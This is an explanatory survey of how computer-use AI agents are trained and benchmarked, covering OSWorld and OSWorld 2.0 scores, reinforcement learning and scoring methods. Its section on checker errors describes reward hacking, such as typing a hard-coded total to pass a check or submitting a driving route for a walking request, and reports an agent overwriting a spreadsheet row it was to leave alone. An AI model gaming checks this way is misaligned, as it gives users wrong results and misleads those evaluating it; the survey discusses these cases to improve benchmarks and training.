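Coding agents can complete many point-and-click tasks from the command line, without using the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents this way on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark designed for agents that use the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 49.9%, or 71.8% and 68.5% in an audited count. The same models score about 78% when they work through the screen.

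Zhou and colleagues made a stricter comparison with 440 tasks in 18 applications. One group of agents could use only the screen. The other could make changes only through ready-made commands for each application, not by editing files directly. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the best agent in each group completed.

| Type of task | Screen only (GPT-5.4) | Commands (GPT-5.5) | Commands after repairs (GPT-5.5) |
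|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Game development | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Agents using the screen did better at first, even with an older model. But the commands were incomplete and could produce only 37.6% of the results the test checked for. The last column shows the scores after Zhou and colleagues added the missing functions. They used the test's own checks to decide what to add, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect. Commands were also faster, taking about three minutes per task before the additions, compared with seven and a half for the screen.

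The rule against editing files probably makes the command line less useful for spreadsheets, where a few lines of Python can read or change any cell. *StateAct*, a system that the software company Salesforce published in July 2026, relies on being able to edit files this way. Its main agent has a command line, Python and a file editor, but no mouse. It looks for where an application stores its data and edits the data there. If a step can only be done on screen, the main agent passes it to a second agent that can click. When the main agent considers the job finished, a separate check examines the saved result without using the main agent's account of its work.

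Yang and colleagues tested this on *OSWORLD 2.0* with Claude Opus 4.8. Strict completion rose from 20.6% with screenshots to 26.9%, and the partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%. The cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The two approaches performed nearly equally on the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, so the advantage seems to depend on long tasks, where small misreadings can add up. The separate check approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it reviewed, often because it misread the same source in the same way as the main agent.

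The main agent used a separate clicking agent in only 28 of the 108 tasks, for 1.1% of its steps, but two of Yang and colleagues' other results suggest that a few steps on the screen can decide whether a task succeeds. When the researchers replaced the clicking agent with a much weaker one, the score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. With only a command line, the agent's partial score was 45.9%, below the screenshot version's. The command-line version also lacked the final check and the helper agents, so the missing mouse may not explain the whole drop.

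The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* opens with the usual argument for having agents use graphical interfaces, which is that much software can't be operated any other way. Yang and colleagues accept that code doesn't help when a script can't dismiss a pop-up, when a value exists only on the screen, or when the task is to make a chart look right. Often the agent also lacks the access that code would need. An employee's agent can open a spreadsheet on the employee's own disk, but not the database behind an insurer's claims website, where customers can only use the form on the page.

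Even where code works, an agent using it can miss information meant for the user. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and APIs. This worked well for structured data, but less well when a requirement appeared only in windows that a person would have clicked through.

Combining commands with clicks is often quicker than clicking alone. CoAct-1 sends each part of a task either to a programming agent or to one that uses the screen. It needed 10 steps on average, compared with 15 for the screen-based GTA-1, according to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026). Alibaba trained its model to choose between the two methods, and commands and clicks are its two most common actions on desktop tasks.

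## How are models trained to act?

A language model learns a good deal about computers from internet text, such as what a spreadsheet formula does and which menu contains the print command, but much less about how to operate them. A forum reply might explain how to extend a sum to row 6, but it rarely records what was on the screen before, where the person clicked and what appeared afterward. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, notes that such records are scarce, whereas mathematics and code are plentiful.

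A model learning to predict text also doesn't have to recover from its mistakes, because its guesses don't change the text it trains on. But an agent that clicks the wrong button has to continue from whatever opens.

In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text-based browser. GPT-3 could already read and summarise web pages, but it hadn't learned the format of the browser's commands. OpenAI therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained the model to predict the commands they issued.

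They also asked people to choose between pairs of answers, about 21,500 times, and trained a second model to predict the choices. Its scores could be used as rewards in reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers. People preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 58% of the time. Picking the top-scoring of 64 generated answers raised this to 68%, and people preferred the answers picked this way to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Developers still usually train agents first by imitation and then with rewards, though for computer tasks the reward now tends to come from checking the result.

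### Learning from recorded work

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, built a tool that records people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes as they work on their own computers. Their dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps. Training raises the probability

P(action | task, earlier steps, current screenshot)

of whatever the person did next, just as text training raises the probability of the next word.

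For each click, Wang and colleagues use a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. If the screenshot were taken at the moment of the click, the pointer would already be on the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

A model trained only to copy the actions in 27,000 trajectories completed just 4.4% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for each step, including whether the previous step had worked, and trained the model to produce such reasoning before acting. With the same number of trajectories, it completed 18.5% of the tasks. Their best model reached 45.0%, but it was also larger and trained on more data.

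ByteDance's team first tried to add reasoning to recordings afterwards, but they couldn't reconstruct what the annotators had been thinking, so they asked annotators to think aloud as they worked. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't match anyone's actual thoughts.

### Why small mistakes grow

A model trained by imitation has examples only of situations that arose in the demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how one mistake can lead to observations that never occur in the demonstrations, where the model is more likely to make another. If every recording of the expense sheet shows someone selecting B7 and typing a formula, a model that selects B8 has no example of what to do next.

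Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average, it will get about 2 steps wrong in a 20-step task and 7 in a 40-step task. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.2 and 0.4 wrong steps. Real models fall between these two cases.

An agent trained to imitate an expert can encounter an unfamiliar history as well as an unfamiliar screen. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that the agent's context includes its own earlier thoughts and actions, which may look unlike an expert's. The paper proposes letting the model being trained start a task, then having a stronger model take over at a random turn. The first model learns from the stronger one's continuation.

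ByteDance uses people in a similar way. The current model proposes an action, and an annotator accepts it or replaces it with a better one. The resulting data covers situations that this particular model gets into. Wang and colleagues also use human mistakes. They train the model on later reasoning that identifies and corrects the error, but not on the wrong step itself.

### Rewarding the whole attempt

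In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself. Software restores a virtual machine to a fixed starting state, and the model works until it reports that the task is finished or runs out of turns. A program called a checker then inspects the machine. For the expense sheet, it might test whether cell B7 contains a formula that gives 600. Any method that produces that result earns the reward, including one that nobody demonstrated.

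A common method is to run several attempts at the same task and compare their rewards. Each attempt gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its own reward and the other two figures come from the whole group. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. This gives

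each success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, however much it contributed. A successful attempt of 100 steps may include a pointless detour, which also gets +1.73. A failed attempt may have 99 good steps and one mistake that ruins it, and all 100 steps get −0.58. Working out which steps caused the success or failure is called the credit assignment problem.

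Comparing attempts solves part of this problem. If all eight start by opening the spreadsheet, the pushes on that step roughly cancel, since 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is about zero. If only the two successful attempts check whether a cell contains text, that step gets a clear push upwards. But attempts soon diverge, and later steps in a long task may not appear in the other attempts, so it then takes many more attempts to tell useful steps from useless ones.

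If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing, even if the attempts took hundreds of steps. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes a simple filter for such tasks. The developers run each candidate task eight times and keep it only if the model succeeds between one and seven times. *SCALECUA* (2026) tracks the model's success on each task during training and directs attempts to tasks at the edge of its ability.

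Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-Master* that a model learning only from its own attempts stays limited by what it can already do, so they look for new skills in tutorial videos. Their software finds moments when the narrator uses a word such as "click" and the picture changes sharply, and a model infers the action. These reconstructions can be wrong, so the team also breaks them into reusable operations, combines the operations into new tasks and has agents carry out those tasks in real software.

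ByteDance assigned credit differently. It used a second network, the value model, to estimate partway through an attempt how well the attempt would turn out, so different steps could receive different credit. In ByteDance's preliminary tests, this method gave higher and steadier rewards than comparing groups, but it needed extra preparation because the value model's early estimates often fell when the actual reward rose.

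### Where do the tasks come from?

Coding benefited early from this kind of training because programmers already write automatic tests. A developer can insert a bug into a working program, ask the model to fix it and run the existing tests to check the result. But a desktop task needs an instruction, a starting state and a checker that fit together. If the task is to sort an inbox, somebody has to fill the inbox first. According to *CUA-Gym*, an expert can spend hours preparing one such task by hand.

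CUA-Gym automates the job with coding agents. One agent prepares two virtual machines, one in its starting state and one with the task done. A second agent writes the checker. This second agent can inspect both machines but not the scripts that produced them, because an agent that did both parts would tend to check for traces of its own method rather than for a finished task. The two agents revise their work until the checker can tell the machines apart. Language models then vote on the quality of the task, and a strong model attempts it, which helps weed out ambiguous or impossible tasks.

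The result is 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of which imitate web applications. Real websites are poorly suited to training because they require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset. With an imitation email service, software can load an empty inbox for one task and a huge backlog for the next. But the imitations leave out things like login procedures, network delays and rare server failures, so a model can't learn to handle them there.

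Training in more environments seems to help, though the evidence is weaker than the team suggests. Spreading 3,000 trajectories over 80 environments instead of 10 gave a modest improvement, and doubling the number of trajectories gave a larger one. The team concludes that more data can't substitute for more environments, but they didn't test this directly by training a model on 6,000 trajectories from 10 environments.

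### How much does reinforcement learning add?

The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning. The scores in the first three rows come from versions of OSWorld, and those in the last row come from tasks the developers held back from training.

| System | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | 62.2 | 72.6 |
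| Qwen-CUA, final round | 73.4 | 77.0 |

The CUA-Gym models also had a short round of imitation training first, but this left the smaller model at about 53%, so its gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed. ByteDance's result is also encouraging because most of its training tasks took place in a browser, yet the skills carried over to the desktop.

Qwen-CUA is the best-documented open computer-use model of 2026, and anyone can download its weights, according to XLANG Lab's *Qwen-CUA*, a page on Hugging Face. The developers built about 40,000 checkable tasks and recorded people working on personalised desktops and in professional software such as Blender. Each update in the final round of training used up to 16 attempts at each of 128 tasks. The full run of 1,000 updates, with up to two million attempts, took about five days on 512 high-end processors. The model's score on tasks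 held back from training peaked after 800 updates and then fell slightly.

That is a lot of computing for 3.6 points. Qwen-CUA scores 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Alibaba's general model Qwen3.7, so much of its advantage probably came from elsewhere. Better data for imitation may explain some of it. In each round, the developers looked for tasks that the latest model couldn't do, collected new demonstrations from people and stronger models, and trained a fresh model on the improved mixture.

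High scores after training don't always carry over to new tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested several models on its own set of checkable desktop tasks. EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, fell from 46.1% on OSWorld to 10.9% on the new tasks, and another small model fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. Even if the new tasks are harder, that can't fully explain the drops, since GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of them. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, completed 58.8%, compared with 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified. The small models had probably learned habits specific to OSWorld's tasks.

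### What if the checker is wrong?

Suppose the checker for the expense sheet tests only whether B7 shows 600. Two of eight attempts type 600 into the cell. The other six repair the formula but miss the amount stored as text, so the total stays at 450. The two that typed the number get +1.73 each, and the six that repaired the formula get −0.58 each. Training will make the model more likely to type in the answer, and the owner may not notice until an amount changes and the total still shows 600.

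Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a driving route can earn credit if the checker verifies only the points along the way. The benchmark's developers look for such loopholes by reading trajectories and having coding agents write tests that try to exploit the checker. They also look for checkers that reject correct answers over harmless formatting, since in training those rejections would steer the model away from good solutions.

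Even an accurate check of the final state can miss damage done along the way. CUA-Gym's checkers can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends with the same file. Its developers acknowledge that keeping the two agents apart reduces reward hacking but doesn't rule it out.

For tasks with no definite final state that a program can test, ByteDance had UI-TARS-2 itself judge attempts from the written record and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, the judge was fairly accurate but passed too many failures. Training still worked, which ByteDance attributes to the many correct steps in failed attempts. CUA-Gym's developers are more wary and cite an earlier system, ZeroGUI, in which false passes made training unstable. Both could be right, because scattered errors mostly add noise, but the model learns to exploit an error that it can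 trigger reliably.

### What do the leading laboratories disclose?

Wang and colleagues complained in 2025 that the training data, architectures and development processes of the most capable computer-use agents were secret. OpenAI had described WebGPT's training in detail, including the number of demonstrations, but its statements about training GPT-6 Astra are much more general, as are Anthropic's about Claude. CUA-Gym's developers call reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the dominant method for training frontier models after the text-prediction stage, so the leading laboratories very likely use it for computer work too. They haven't published how they build their checkers or how much they rely on human recordings.

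Published methods can produce capable open models. Qwen-CUA scores slightly higher on OSWorld-Verified than Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 83.4%. But several open projects have also trained on data from closed models. Wang and colleagues used Claude to write the reasoning in their data, and 8,000 of the trajectories for their largest model came from a system built on OpenAI's o3. CUA-Gym's models were first trained to imitate 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of what the laboratories keep secret therefore reaches open models through the behaviour of the agents they sell.

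## How well do agents operate desktop software in tests?

Most of the desktop scores in the last two sections come from one family of tests called OSWorld. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three partner institutions released the first version in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in everyday software, such as the office suite LibreOffice, the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document.

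Each OSWorld task starts on a virtual machine running the real programs, with the necessary files in place. The agent can use any method. When it stops, a script written for that task checks the result, for example by reading the line spacing from the saved document. In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to XLANG Lab's project web page, *OSWorld*. The models failed mostly because they couldn't find the right control on the screen or lacked knowledge of how to operate the software.

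### Repairing the test

Maintaining the test took more effort than its developers expected. They checked the tasks in four rounds before release, but by July 2025 users had reported about 300 more problems, and roughly ten people spent about two months on repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the problems and announces the repaired version.

Some tasks broke because websites changed. One relied on a download option that speedtest.net later removed, and other sites began to block automated visitors. In other cases, the checker rejected reasonable solutions. In the line-spacing task, an empty line separates the two paragraphs. Double-spacing that line and leaving it alone are equally reasonable, but a checker that accepts only one fails agents that choose the other.

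XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, so that new scores would remain comparable with old ones. Some of the repaired checkers give partial credit, such as a score anywhere from 0 to 1 for comparing documents. The official "success rate" is therefore an average score, as *Work2Skill* (2026) explains. It is probably close to the share of tasks finished, but not identical to it.

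### Passing the human figure

In July 2025, the best agent on the repaired test, CoAct-1, scored 60.76%. In December, an agent that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, according to the news site AIgazine. That is about a quarter of a percentage point above the human score, a difference of less than one task out of 369. GPT-5.4 exceeded the human score by a wider margin in March 2026, with 75%, according to the blog Future Humanism (2026).

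By June, GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from developers' own documents. Leading agents were above 85% in July, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reported a score of 88.6% for a model called NorthCUA-Pro. It was tested on 361 of the tasks because XLANG Lab lets testers leave out eight that depend on Google Drive.

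According to the 2024 paper that introduced OSWorld, the human figure comes from computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't used the programs or seen the tasks before. People with more experience could probably beat it. For example, someone who edits images in GIMP every day would probably do better on the GIMP tasks. The students also worked on the tasks before the repairs, so flaws in the test may have caused some of their failures.

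XLANG Lab nevertheless kept the old human score of 72% for the repaired test. It divided CoAct-1's score of 60.76% by that figure and announced that the agent had reached 84.4% of human capability. By the same calculation, an agent that completed every task would reach 139%.

### What does a score of 85% leave out?

The tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and few involve more than two programs. *OSWORLD 2.0*, from the same lab, concludes that high scores on such tasks overstate real progress. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar criticism, adding that many of the tasks can be done without the graphical interface. As an earlier section noted, coding agents solved about half of the repaired tasks from the command line, so OSWorld only partly tests the ability to use a screen.

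*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on longer tasks. Its 305 tasks use an average of 3.45 programs each, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. The tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent must complete each subgoal in a task before starting the next. If a test checks only the finished product, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero.

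To tell such attempts apart, Wang and colleagues had a language model judge every step from the screenshots. They compared its judgments with more than 67,000 labels from human annotators. The best judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether a subgoal had been completed, compared with 95.6% for a person. It was much worse at recognising steps where the subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu lacked the necessary option.

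Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these tasks. This score appears strict, because the paper counts only tasks with all subgoals completed. The paper contrasts it with 83.4% on OSWorld, but R&D World lists the same OSWorld score for the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison may mix two models. Even when Opus 5 completed every subgoal, it sometimes spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to any of them.

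Checkers still make mistakes after the repairs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five tests had scored as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified. Two language models examined every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The tests' verdict was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task concerns the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

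For OSWorld alone, 10 of the 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. At that rate, about 2.6 of the 15 points lost by an agent that scores 85% would be due to test errors, and its score should be nearer to 88%. The rate is probably higher for strong agents, because they have fewer real failures but are still marked as failing every impossible task. However, Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures. If checkers also pass some bad work, the errors could cancel out or even make the scores too high. The samples were also small, and the reviewers often disagreed on the harder cases.

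### An expense claim that changes partway through

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0, a separate test of 108 longer jobs. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as a task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per job.

The jobs come from fields such as research, finance, engineering and video production. They use ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In some jobs, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent can question a user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has only certain facts about the job.

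The main example in *OSWORLD 2.0* is a request to submit a travel expense claim through an old-fashioned system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to do roughly the following:

1. Read a guide, already open on the screen, to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload.
2. Find the receipts and e-tickets in the email account, work out the correct amounts and match them with the charges at the bank.
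3. Look up the employee's details in an earlier expense report, because the request doesn't include them.
4. Notice an email that arrives partway through and changes the claim, then go back over entries it has already made.
5. Ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence that the documents can't settle.
6. Attach the supporting documents, review the claim and submit it.

The task is difficult because a fact from step 1 determines what belongs in a field at step 6, perhaps 200 actions later, and step 4 can make earlier work wrong. No single step is very hard. Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through to the claim, but submitted it with errors in the details of the daily allowances and attachments.

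About 90% of the jobs came from a small team of trained annotators. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and their own use of the software, and took ideas from online forums and their own work. A practising accountant or engineer might have set different requirements. Two people completed each job before release, which shows that the jobs are possible, but this was for quality control and didn't measure a human score like the 72.36%.

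### Two ways to score unfinished work

A finance department might well return the claim that Opus 4.7 submitted, even though most of the work was done. OSWorld 2.0 deals with such cases by giving two scores. It checks an average of 27 points per job, such as whether a field holds the right value, and weights them by importance. Let sᵢ be the share of the available credit that an agent earned on job i, from 0 to 1, and let N be the number of jobs. As *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out, the scores are

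partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

strict completion = 100 × (number of jobs with sᵢ = 1) / N.

Suppose an agent fully completes two of ten jobs and earns 70% of the credit on each of the other eight. Its partial score is (2 × 100 + 8 × 70) / 10 = 76%, but its strict completion rate is 20%. Reporting that the agent "completes 76% of jobs" would give nearly four times its actual completion rate.

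The table shows some of the launch results from *OSWORLD 2.0*. All the agents worked from screenshots, used their highest reasoning setting and could take up to 500 steps.

| Model | Actions per step | Strict, % | Partial, % | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2 | 48.9 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0 | 49.5 | $26 |
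| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6 | 22.1 | $7 |

The best agent finished about 22 of the 108 jobs, or 20.6%. Its average score across all the jobs was 54.8%, so it must have averaged (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6), or about 43%, on the jobs it didn't finish.

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 by partial score but five points behind by strict completion, probably because it more often completed part of a job, while Opus 4.7 was more likely either to finish or to earn nothing. GPT-5.5 earned nothing on 19% of the jobs analysed, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 finished more jobs than GPT-5.5 but wrote six times as much text per job, including its reasoning. This extra effort added 7.6 points to strict completion and 5.3 to the partial score.

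Neither score measures usefulness directly. A claim with one missing attachment gets the same strict completion score as a blank form, although a person who knew the attachment was missing could add it in a minute. On the partial score, the nearly complete claim earns credit even though it may be worthless until someone finds the error. Strict completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it, while the partial score is a better indication of how much work might remain for someone who plans to check everything anyway.

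Scripts do most of the scoring, but a language model grades the criteria that require judgment, such as whether an email suits the situation. These criteria account for 11.5% of the total credit.

### Where the long jobs went wrong

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while colleagues send it messages. One message overrides an earlier instruction, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

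Other failures came from guessing or from not knowing the field. In an application for a US exchange visitor's document, weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence, although they could have asked the user for it. In FreeCAD, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. They had the dimensions they needed to find the error by measuring the part, as an engineer would.

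Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of each model's effort. *OSWORLD 2.0* suggests that more checking would help. That seems likely for the expense claim, where the rules were available throughout, but checking would help less with the bracket if the agent didn't know what to measure.

The two leading models at launch also had different strengths. On jobs that need exact placement or geometry, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, compared with 43.9% for Opus 4.7. On jobs where the agent should ask the user something, Opus 4.7 led 52.0% to 43.1%, though there were only six such jobs.

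Jobs that are easy for people were often hard for agents. Of the jobs that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning that the models' average partial score was above 70%. Another 44% were hard, with an average below 30%. Some of these jobs depend on things a person does without thinking, such as closing a pop-up that moves or watching an edited video to see whether it looks right.

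### Scores since June

Later models have done much better, but testers have also changed the tasks and the checkers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports 41.7% strict completion and a partial score of 77.9%. On average, the model finished about 45 of the 108 jobs per run and earned 62% of the credit on the others. Anthropic used the August version of the test, with later repairs by its developers and others that Anthropic had proposed, and warns against comparing the results directly with those from earlier versions. The model scored zero on any job that its safeguards interrupted, which probably lowered the result.

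OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with no strict score alongside it. The score covers a subset of jobs that work without internet access, 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent*. Steel.dev, a website that collects such results with notes on how each tester obtained them, lists several other systems.

| System | Strict, % | Partial, % | Jobs and settings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
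| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | All 108 with repairs; 500 steps; average of five runs | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 75.4 | Same as for Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1 | 72.9 | Same as for Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0 | 66.9 | August version; Meta's own scaffold | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Run by Snorkel AI; 500 steps | Steel.dev |
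| NorthCUA-Pro | 30.6 | 66.8 | All 108 | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| Sai (Simular) | 28.3 | 73.0 | Run by Simular; $15.70 per job | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Run by Snorkel AI; 500 steps | Steel.dev |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 | Average of 207 steps per job | *Qwen-CUA* |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6 | Offline jobs; best reasoning setting | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | 70.5 | Offline jobs; highest reasoning setting | Steel.dev |
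| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2 | Offline jobs; 500 steps; best of three runs | Steel.dev |

Steel.dev has no score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the only Gemini 4 model it lists is Argon. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the systems. Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the benchmark, so even Snorkel's runs of other companies' models aren't fully independent of it. The official leaderboard was not updated from 25 June until at least 3 September, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

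Claude Opus 5's four partial scores show roughly how much the settings matter. Snorkel measured 68.3%, and the benchmark's creators measured 70.2% on the offline jobs. Anthropic first reported 70.6%, then 75.4% after the repairs. That seven-point range is wider than the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A fairer comparison of those two is how far each leads Opus 5 on the same set of jobs. Fable 5.1 leads by 2.5 points on the repaired jobs and GPT-6 Astra by 2.4 on the offline ones, so the published scores give little reason to prefer either.

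The settings also complicate the comparison with June. Strict completion doubled from 20.6% to 41.7% in about ten weeks, but some of that increase probably came from the repairs. Opus 5 scored 31.4% in Snorkel's run and 39.6% in Anthropic's repaired version. Progress was still fast, since even 31.4% is well above the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 scored at launch.

A limit on steps can affect scores more than the choice of model. With 150 steps, Claude Opus 4.7 has a partial score of 20.3% on Yutori's list, compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.5. With 500 steps, they are about equal. In the shorter runs, Opus 4.7 took one action per step while GPT-5.5 could take several, so the limit cut off many more of Opus 4.7's attempts.

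### Three scores of about 72%

Partial scores are easy to misread when they aren't labeled as partial. In the text of its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but it labels the score as partial only in a table further down the page. Websites that follow the test also show different scores. Epoch AI charts strict completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it separates them better. The same run of Claude Opus 4.8 can therefore appear as 20.6% in one place and 54.8% in another.

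GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% is especially easy to misread because it nearly matches two scores on much shorter tasks. In 2024, the students completed 72.36% of the original tasks, which take about two minutes each. The agent built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.6% on tasks of that kind in December 2025. Astra's score is the average credit it earned on 1.6-hour jobs, and a reader who compares it with the students' score might conclude that Astra does those jobs about as reliably as people do.

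GPT-6 Astra's partial score is also a poor guide to how many jobs it finished. Simular's agent Sai and Claude Fable 5 have nearly the same partial score, 73.0% and 72.9%, but Sai finished 28.3% of the jobs and Fable 5 finished 36.1%. Part of that gap may come from differences in their test settings. Even so, the results OpenAI has published are consistent with Astra finishing a share of jobs anywhere in that range, or somewhat outside it.

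## Why do agents fail more often as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and one unrepaired mistake makes the task fail. The chance of completing an n-step task is then pⁿ.

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right. On a task of 30 steps, roughly the length of an OSWorld task, it succeeds 0.99³⁰ = 74% of the time. On a task of 318 steps, the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made on OSWorld 2.0, it succeeds 4% of the time.

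If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent finishes the 318-step job 73% of the time.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.7% | 97% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task an agent can do at a given success rate s:

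H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. An agent with a 99.9% chance per step has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which looks like slowing progress, although the second agent can do tasks ten times as long.

The two OSWorld tests give a rough check of the model. Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the long jobs, which corresponds to getting about 99.5% of steps right, counting mistakes it later repaired as correct. At that rate, it should complete 85% of 30-step tasks. It scores about 78% on the original test, which is fairly close for such a crude model, given that the jobs differ in much more than length.

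### Measuring length in human time

Steps are an awkward unit of task length because one agent may fill in a form with 38 tool calls and another with 10. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts.

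METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then gets six runs at every task, and reviewers look for runs that scored well by exploiting a loophole. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

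P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out in August 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform* (tdko, 2025). Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

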